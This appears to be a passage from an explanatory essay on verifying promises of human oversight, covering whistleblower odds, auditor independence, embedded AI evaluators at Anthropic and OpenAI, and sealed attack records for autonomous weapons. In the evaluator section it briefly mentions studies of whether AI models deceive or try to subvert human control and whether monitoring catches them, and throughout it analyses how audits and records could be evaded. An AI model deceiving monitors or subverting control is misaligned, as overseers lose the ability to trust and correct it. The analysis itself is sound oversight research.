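Suppose each person who knows that a company has removed human oversight has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of n insiders reports it that year is then 1 − 0.99^n, by the formula used earlier for sampling.

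| Informed insiders | Chance of at least one report in a year |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 41 | 34% |
| 200 | 87% |

With 41 insiders, the chance of a report just passes the one-third needed to deter cheating when the rival retaliates. But automation leaves fewer people who could report it, and B may need to tell only the officer, an engineer and a manager. For ten insiders to be as likely to produce a report as 200 with a 1% chance each, each of the ten would need an 18% chance of coming forward. If a reward doubled each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one of the ten came forward would still be only 18%.

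The nine officers who leave when B automates are an exception. They know why they left, they no longer fear dismissal, and the EU directive covers them as former workers. But after a year or two they can't say whether B has hired new officers, so their evidence is best soon after the change.

The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, which is doubtful among colleagues who share managers and contracts. If people at half of all companies feel safe and each have a 2% chance of reporting, while everyone at the other half is too frightened to speak, the average is still 1%, but the chance of a report from a company with 200 insiders falls from 87% to 49%. With ten insiders it hardly changes, from 10% to 9%. Having many insiders therefore raises the chance of a report by less than the formula implies.

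People may also leave reporting to each other. If each person's chance of reporting fell from 1% in a group of ten to 0.05% in a group of 200, both groups would have about a 10% chance of producing a report.

Even a 1% yearly chance of each insider exposing a secret may be too high an estimate. Volkswagen's test-detecting software stayed secret from the public for more than eight years. If 25 people had known about it throughout, each with a 1% yearly chance of exposing it, the secret would have had only a 13% chance of lasting eight years.

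### False reports and how to check them

Insiders may falsely report that human oversight has been removed. A dismissed officer may want revenge, a competitor may pay for a damaging story, and an honest employee may misunderstand what a program does. False reports are a particular problem for lenders that keep their staff, because they have more people who could make one.

Suppose 70 of 100 lenders keep human oversight and have 200 informed employees each, while the other 30 have automated and have ten each. Suppose also that each informed employee has a 1% yearly chance of reporting a lender that has automated, and a 0.1% yearly chance of falsely reporting one that hasn't. Each year, about 13 of the lenders with human oversight and three of the automated ones would then be reported. Only about one in five accused lenders would have automated, even though an employee of an automated lender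 is ten times as likely to make a true accusation as an employee of another lender is to make a false one. If A automated whenever it heard an accusation, it would usually be punishing a lender that had kept its promise.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a true report. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), an American accounting consultancy, recounts how a man named Vines sent his concerns about the hospital company HealthSouth to its auditor, Ernst & Young, which reportedly ignored him. In early 2003 he posted online, correctly, that the company had invented assets to trick the auditors. A reader replied, "If you really had information, you would have shorted the stock".

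A report is easier to check if it contains details. "B ignores its own rules" gives a regulator little to investigate, but the numbers of 20 refused applications would let it look for those refusals in the log. To check a claim of rubber-stamping, the regulator could interview other officers separately, compare their accounts with file-opening times and plant test cases. The informant's motives matter little if the records confirm the story. The EU directive accordingly protects informants whatever their motives, including those who make honest mistakes, and requires penalties for those who knowingly report something false.

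The AI Office has had formal powers to investigate providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". That could be a poor first response to a report that human oversight is missing, because a company that learned of the inquiry could restore oversight before anyone checked.

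### Whether a rival would find out

California exempts employees' reports from its public records law. The Attorney General may share them with other parts of government and, from 2027, must publish a yearly summary that gives anonymised totals and omits trade secrets. A developer could read in the summary that the state had reviewed six reports without learning whether any concerned its closest rival.

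European authorities must also protect trade secrets, and must keep the accused company's identity confidential while they investigate. Employees can go public if an authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. If B's officer waited the three months, B would save about $135,000 in wages before A heard anything.

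An officer who left B for a job at A could tell A that B had removed human oversight. But neither SB 53 nor the EU directive protects a private disclosure to a competitor, so B could sue for breach of confidence. A would also have to decide whether to remove its own officers on the word of someone it had just hired.

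## Can paid auditors be trusted to report what they find?

A loan officer who moves from B to A can describe what B is doing, but A can't check the account and may have no right to hear it. An auditor can enter B's office openly, compare the log with the payroll and tell A only whether B kept its promise. But B would normally choose and pay the auditor, and might not rehire one that reported bad news.

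### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor who measures their pollution in three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

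The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept it.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
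- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Incentive pay.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the other 240 factories to see how honest the ordinary audits were. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Such false reports were 80% less likely under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues report that ordinary auditors listed 7% of factories as over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true share was 59%.

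Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules, and the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm's work under the two systems gave the same result, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the factories under the new rules got all four together. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 factories each. The researchers found some evidence that incentive pay helped in the second year, but that evidence did not come from a randomised comparison.

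They also argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still accept a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would be less effective if factories could still choose their auditor, because auditors known to be lenient would keep getting work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

For lenders, the closest equivalent to a back-check is to have a second person decide a sample of refused applications again, as suggested earlier. This tests the decision but doesn't show how carefully B's officer read the file.

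In Gujarat, many false readings were just below the legal limit, where they attracted little attention. If the standard for a loan review were 12 minutes and most lenders' auditors reported averages between 12 and 12.5 minutes, a regulator would have reason to suspect the reports before visiting anyone. A very low audit fee would be another warning. Deciding 59 refusals again at 12 minutes each takes almost 12 hours, so an auditor paid for three hours hasn't done it.

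### Fees and consulting work at Enron

The American energy company Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief, and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. A committee of Enron's board reported in February 2002 that Andersen had received $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnership deals, so it was auditing transactions it had helped to design. The committee also found that Andersen had failed to bring its concerns about Enron's controls to the board.

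In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to a record of the meeting, the fees could reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards, Enron complained about objections from one of Andersen's internal accounting experts, and Andersen took him off Enron's affairs, so Enron got rid of a critic without having to dismiss its auditor.

A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. By then Congress had barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. That removed one source of pressure on auditors, but a $25 million audit fee alone might have made Andersen reluctant to lose Enron as a client.

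A lender should therefore not hire an auditor that also sells it scoring software or advice on organising reviews. This separation may be harder for AI developers. For example, Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate its models. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in protecting AI's reputation even when it isn't advising Anthropic.

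### Documents from the client at Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The money was supposed to be in bank accounts that a trustee held for the company in Asia. EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for years. According to the Financial Times, from 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly about the accounts, and relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. When EY sought confirmation for the 2019 financial statements, two Philippine banks said the documents in their names were false.

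EY called the affair an elaborate fraud that even extensive auditing might not have uncovered. A special investigator for the German parliament found in 2021 that EY had missed warning signs and accepted executives' oral assurances on important points. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000, fined five individual auditors, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies.

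An auditor who didn't depend on the client's fees would not have been enough here, because even an honest auditor can approve false accounts if all the evidence passes through the client. B could likewise give its auditor a spreadsheet of review times and a list of satisfied staff. The auditor should rely on the outside records described earlier, such as tax records of wages and deposited checkpoints of the log, and get them without B's help.

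### Choosing among rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the most generous, and the others usually earned little.

This kind of shopping distorts the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that B keeps human oversight. If B privately consults three auditors, who err independently, and publishes only the most favourable opinion, its chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Auditors who want the work also have a reason to relax their standards, which raises the chance further.

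The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that got this rating that year, 83% later lost it. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and states, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay almost $864 million.

Falling house prices and poor models explain many of the wrong ratings, but research also points to the agencies' incentives. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

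### How far an audit reaches

An auditor's "pass" can mean anything from a few interviews to years of access. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest, AAL-1, gives limited assurance from a time-limited audit. The highest, AAL-4, is meant to give very high assurance through continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors at AAL-2 and above have deep access for at least several months, examine governance and security as well as the AI systems, and may interview staff about how the work is done in practice.

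For lender B, an AAL-1 audit might check a sample of signed refusals over two weeks. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview officers and follow refusals through several busy months. Only an audit at the highest level would try to rule out a shadow system or a second set of records. If B published only the word "audited", A couldn't tell which level of audit B had paid for. Bodkin and colleagues add that no existing scheme tests whether staff understand the work they approve.

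### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge. The arrangements that followed are the closest AI developers have to a resident auditor.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions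 of certain sensitive information.

Redactions can remove a great deal, as they did from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot to a rival, because the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the rival would learn of the cheating in time to respond.

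Terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the unredacted report.

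Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says OpenAI isn't allowed to demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation makes OpenAI answerable for the statement, but it is still evidence from the client, like Wirecard's documents. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

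Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) both note that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that narrower access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Still, the terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary.

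None of these projects audits human oversight in the way lender A needs. OpenAI's assessors mostly study how models behave and whether monitoring systems catch misbehavior. Finding out how long people spend on an agent's proposal before approving a training run would need a different assignment, though the same access to staff and records would help.

### Who can silence the auditor?

| | Ordinary audit in Gujarat | Reformed audit in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
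|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | Chance | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | The factory | A common fund | METR's own funders | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI |
| Who can end the access? | The factory, by not rehiring | Not the factory | Anthropic | OpenAI decides on access beyond the agreed terms |
| What can the company keep out of the report? | Bad readings, by choosing a lenient auditor | Nothing | Certain sensitive information | Non-public information and results on internal models |

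METR is in a stronger financial position than Gujarat's auditors. It took no payment from Anthropic for assessing the company's research, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But METR can't study Anthropic's internal work without Anthropic's permission, so its need for access could influence it the way fees influence an accountant.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties would remain even if someone else paid or appointed METR.

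Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor has a reason to please a client that might one day buy it, even if the assessment is free. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may reduce this problem.

### Reputation as a deterrent

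Auditors often reply that they can't afford to lie, because nobody would pay for the opinion of a firm known for false ones. Suppose B's auditor makes $20,000 a year in profit from B and expects to keep it as a client for ten years. If the auditor honestly reports rubber-stamping, it risks losing $200,000. If it has 50 such clients and would lose them all once a false report was exposed, it would lose $10 million. Lying then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 2%.

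The chance of exposure may well be higher than 2% for false accounts, because a company that reports money it doesn't have eventually runs short of cash. A lender that rubber-stamps refusals can stay in business indefinitely, and the people it refuses don't know how their files were handled. Fear of losing their reputation would therefore deter auditors of human oversight from false reporting less than it deters accountants, unless someone checked their work. Back-checks on 20% of audits, as in Gujarat, would raise the chance of exposure far above 2% if they could reliably detect a false report.

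Reputation also belongs to the firm, while individual partners make the decisions. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had good reason not to risk its reputation to keep the client. But losing Enron could have damaged the careers of the partners who served it.

METR's conduct offers some support for the auditors' argument. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic gave METR wider access five months later, so METR kept its role despite the criticism. A company that wants outsiders to believe a favourable report also benefits more from an evaluator known for criticism. That benefit would shrink if METR found something that could stop the company's work.

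### Changing who appoints and pays

A regulator or an industry body could assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy. The cost to lenders would be small. Re-examining 60 of B's refusals each month, at 12 minutes each, would take an auditor 144 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that is $14,400, or about 14 cents for each of B's 100,000 refusals. Interviews and back-checks would add to the cost, but B saves $562,500 a year in wages.

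Companies that benefit from choosing their auditor have little reason to support a system that takes away that choice. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Gujarat, the Indian state they had studied, began assigning auditors randomly in 2015.

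Anthropic has endorsed part of this reform. It called pooled or government funding better than paying Accenture directly, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A common fund would not settle these questions, and Anthropic would still choose its evaluators unless it gave up that right too.

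Rotation, which forces a company to change its auditor every few years, is easier to introduce but weaker. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same factory, yet the ordinary audits were still unreliable. An auditor who must leave B soon has less to lose by reporting B's failings, but still wants a reputation that appeals to the next client. A new auditor also needs time to learn how B works. American law requires the lead partner to rotate but not the firm, although after Enron three former SEC chairmen argued for rotating firms.

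Liability would deter auditors more if the rivals who rely on their reports could sue. After Wirecard, Germany raised the limit on damages for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company from €4 million to €16 million, and removed it for gross negligence. But lender A has no contract with lender B's auditor. In a leading British case of 1990, the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on its accounts to buy shares. The lenders' agreement would therefore have to let each claim against the other's auditor. Very large damages might also frighten good auditors away, or lead them to qualify their reports so heavily that A learned nothing from them.

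Using several auditors at once reverses the effect of shopping if B has to publish all their opinions. With the same 20% chance of wrongly passing B, three independent auditors would all do so less than 1% of the time. But requiring a pass from all three would hurt honest lenders. If each auditor had a 10% chance of wrongly failing A, at least one of the three would do so 27% of the time. Going by the majority would wrongly pass B about 10% of the time and wrongly fail A about 3% of the time. This protection fails if all three auditors rely on the same false spreadsheet. OpenAI's four assessors don't provide it either, since they mostly examine different things.

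Most of these reforms also need more auditors than AI developers can now find. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered for the new system than it had room for, so the researchers could choose among them by lot. Few organisations can assess a leading AI developer, and one of them, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. People with the right skills often come from the companies they would audit, or could earn more there. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. That should train more people, but many of them would depend on a developer's money. Auditors are easier to find for lenders, because thousands of experienced loan officers, including the nine that B no longer employs, could judge whether a colleague had read a file.

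## Could states check each other's promises of human control over weapons?

Unlike rival lenders, rival states have no regulator they can ask to assign auditors, and an army at war is very unlikely to let an outsider sit beside its drone operators. Each side may still want people to decide on attacks, since machines could kill civilians by mistake or turn a minor clash into a war within seconds. But each also has a strong reason to cheat, because a weapon that doesn't wait for a person's approval can fire first.

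*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) notes that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has any compliance measures. Neither weapon decides many battles, but autonomous weapons might, so a state that gave them up would want evidence that its enemies had done the same.

### Two weapons that look the same

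If a treaty banned all armed drones, inspectors could look for bomb bays or for mounting points under the fuselage. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it too late for such a ban because around 40 countries already own armed drones. If a treaty banned only autonomous drones, inspectors would have to distinguish them from remotely piloted ones that look the same. The only difference may be whether the software waits for an operator's command before attacking.

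Inspecting a weapon's software wouldn't prove that a human controls it. Armed forces would find the inspection far too intrusive, and a state could install a different version once the inspectors had left. Software also doesn't leave particles for inspectors to find, as uranium work does. Gubrud and Altmann think a state would struggle to hide the extensive testing that a powerful autonomous weapon needs. But a simple one takes only basic programming skills, according to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that work without an operator.

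Accusations are therefore hard to resolve. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency acknowledged that Turkish systems could do this but denied that anyone had used the drone that way, so counting Kargu-2s would not have shown who was right.

Better evidence of autonomous killing has since come from Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones' maker, not an inspector, said AI had identified the targets.

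### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards. Their treaty would require a person to select each target and order each attack, with a narrow exception for defences against incoming missiles that people are too slow to stop. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons with a treaty body. Each weapon and each control console carries a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to everyone.
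2. The operator and the commander each hold a physical key that contains an identity code. The weapon can't operate without these keys.
3. When the operator orders an attack, the console saves what the operator saw, the commands, both identity codes and a video of the operator's hands and screen. The state keeps this record.
4. The console's glass box computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the command.
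5. The weapon's glass box detects the firing, as an airliner's recorder detects the autopilot's status, and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its hash and time to the weapon.
6. Inspectors visit periodically to download the hashes and times and to check the boxes.
7. Months later, the treaty body chooses some attacks, either at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks the state for the full records.

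The treaty body can then test whether

H(console record) = stored console hash

H(weapon record) = stored weapon hash

time of command < time of firing

and whether the weapon's box contains the console's hash. If the state had changed a single frame of the video, the first test would fail. The third would expose an order that someone gave only after the weapon had fired. The console's hash in the weapon's box is evidence that the two were in contact during the attack.

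The state thus commits to one account of each attack before it knows which ones the treaty body will examine. The body doesn't need to examine many. If a state made 10,000 attacks in a year and 5% of the records showed no human command, 59 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those records, by the sampling formula used earlier. The state would hand over less than 0.6% of its records.

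### Would the checks reveal too much?

The main objection is that no army would show outsiders how it fights. Altmann agrees that live monitoring would be too intrusive, because it could hamper operations and leak information to the enemy. Under the scheme, a state at first shares only the hashes, which nobody can turn back into video. It hands over the records once they no longer affect the fighting, after some months but probably not much more than a year. Altmann adds that the extra equipment would cost little, because armed forces already record their remote attacks routinely.

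This reply works better for short wars than for long ones. The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years, and a year-old video could still reveal how well a drone's camera works at night. A stolen hash database would also reveal how many attacks a state had made, and when, because the times are stored with the hashes, though Gubrud and Altmann expect a thief to find only gibberish.

They also expect the state to reveal only selected details of an attack. A single hash doesn't allow this, because the treaty body needs the whole record to recompute it. With the Merkle trees described earlier, a state could hash the operator's video, the commands and the drone's images separately, then hand over the video and commands but withhold the images. But without the images, the treaty body couldn't judge whether the operator could tell a soldier from a civilian.

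Waiting a year has another cost, because a state that cheats may have won the war before anyone asks for its records.

### Evidence from wreckage and behaviour

Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, proposes methods that need no cooperation from the suspected state. Investigators would look at how weapons behave in combat and examine the ones that crash.

If a drone reacts much faster than a person could, it probably acted by itself. The number of attacks in a short time is another clue. Suppose 300 drones strike separate targets within a minute. If a person needs at least 20 seconds to decide on a target, one operator could order at most three of those attacks, so the state would need at least 100 operators to control them all. Drones that follow preset GPS routes could also strike many places at once without choosing any targets, so it matters whether the swarm adapts to unexpected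 events.

Wreckage may contain flight logs, images and video. Kallenborn would treat a drone's inability to receive remote commands as strong evidence of autonomy, and the lack of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence against it. Finding such a chip proves little, since a drone may use it only to steer towards a target a person has chosen.

Both of the stronger inferences have exceptions. A drone with no receiver may be flying to a target that a person chose before launch. If hobbyists can build an autonomous turret, a crude autonomous weapon may not need a specialised chip.

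Kallenborn admits that military drones are harder to analyse than commercial ones and may encrypt their data or self-destruct. A drone that explodes on its target also leaves less to examine than one that misses, so investigators would mostly see the failures. They could also use intercepted orders, military doctrine and public statements, but a state that wanted to hide its autonomous weapons would control the doctrine and the statements.

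### Refused, missing and forged records

A state can refuse to hand over a record. The treaty body would know that the attack had taken place, because it holds the hash, but not whether a person had ordered it. The state might say that the record was still secret or that an air raid had destroyed it, and either could be true. Neither version of the scheme sets a penalty for refusing, so a guilty state would do better to refuse than to supply proof against itself.

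Wreckage is available without the state's consent, but the enemy usually collects it. The enemy has reason to make a false accusation and could remove a receiver before showing anyone the drone. The treaty body would need to examine the wreck where it fell, or at least compare several wrecks from different places.

Records that were never made are a greater danger than records a state refuses to hand over. A state could attack with unregistered drones that have no glass boxes, and a random sample of the stored hashes would never include those attacks. But the side under attack knows when and where drones struck it. It could give the treaty body the time of a strike and ask whether any hash matches, much as an inspector can check refusal letters against a lender's log. Someone would also have to confirm from the debris that a drone, not a shell, caused the damage.

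The number of weapons makes checking these promises difficult. Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn. Altmann's assurance about costs is less convincing for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once.

A state would find it hard to forge a record after an attack, since the new record would not match the hash. It would have to forge the record before the console's box sealed it, and do this for every autonomous attack, because it couldn't know which ones the treaty body would choose. A computer could perhaps generate the video automatically, but it would be simpler to have a soldier press the button whenever the software was about to fire anyway. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command.

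### Jammed links and lost weapons

In their scheme, the console sends its hash to the weapon immediately after the attack. If the enemy jams the radio link at that moment, the hash never arrives, and an honest state loses its evidence that console and weapon were in contact. A dishonest state could also blame jamming for hashes it never sent. Sending the hash with the command would help, because any weapon that received the command would also have the hash.

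Jamming also gives states a reason to cheat, since a drone that has lost contact with its operator is useless unless it can attack on its own. But jamming can help Kallenborn's method, because a drone that found and struck a new target while its link was jammed was probably choosing for itself. If the drone was already approaching the target when the link failed, a person may have chosen that target earlier.

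If a weapon crashes in enemy territory, the state that used it loses the glass box and can no longer produce the weapon's record. However, the enemy can give the box to the treaty body, and the wreck becomes available for forensic examination.

Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack are harder to check. Altmann suggests sending the weapon's data to the control station beforehand and computing both hashes there. Both records would then come from equipment in one place, controlled by one state, so their agreement would be weaker evidence. Altmann writes that the rules for such weapons still need working out and that nobody has yet systematically studied how states might cheat.

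### Commanders who approve without looking

A person may order every attack without examining any of them. An Israeli officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by the Lavender system, and each of those decisions would still have produced a valid record of human approval.

The proposed record could reveal more about such approvals than a lender's log does, because it includes the operator's screen. An inspector could see whether the operator had looked at a clear picture of a tank or only at a box that the software had labelled "tank". The identity codes could also help the inspector work out how quickly operators ordered attacks. If ten operators' codes covered the 300 strikes in the earlier example, they had each ordered an average of 30 attacks in a minute, or one every two seconds.

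But the record begins just before the operator selects the target. Unless the treaty required a longer recording, a commander who had watched a building for three hours would look much the same in the record as one who had glanced at it for 20 seconds. Kallenborn's method wouldn't help, because a drone flies and explodes the same way however carefully someone approved the attack.

Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to be able to distinguish fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire if the information isn't good enough. Few armies that use AI to find targets would accept this standard.

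### What states have promised so far

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Neither statement included a way to verify it. Checking records afterwards would be a poor substitute, because a machine might already have started a nuclear war by then. The promises are more credible than their terms suggest, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine even if a rival had done so. But they do not specify how far a leader may rely on software that reports an incoming attack.

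For other weapons, a UN group of government experts has drafted possible rules. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would require each state to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war. It encourages states to voluntarily exchange their practices on legal reviews of new weapons, but contains no duty to record attacks or report them to other states.

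The text also does not require a person to order each attack. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states could provide by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out autonomously. In the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 talks, Türkiye stressed that the text did not require constant direct human control. Gubrud and Altmann's records would therefore be used to check a promise that most states have not made. A glass box could still seal the limits a commander set before launch, so that the treaty body could later check whether the weapon stayed within them.

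An earlier draft included a weaker requirement, that states ensure the effects of autonomous weapons were "traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the drafters had deleted this. Traceability was back by July, according to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Traceability would oblige an army to keep some records, but the earlier wording would have made them useful to its own commanders, not its rivals. The ICRC's own proposed additions, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, didn't include verification either.

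Even duties that states would carry out internally met resistance. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, the Chair explained that one paragraph had been reduced to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Governments with that concern would probably object much more strongly to handing over videos of their attacks.

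The experts adopted their report by consensus the next day. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without its operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the combination may change from one attack to the next. Inspectors might then not know in advance which equipment needed a glass box. The definition also depends on what the software could do. Inspection can't establish that, and Gubrud and Altmann's scheme checks only what happened in a given attack.

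On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons but did not agree to negotiate a treaty, so the rules may not be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

States could test sealed records before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests they begin voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary who holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. Two rivals could try this first on military exercises, where the videos would reveal less and a refusal would be harder to excuse.
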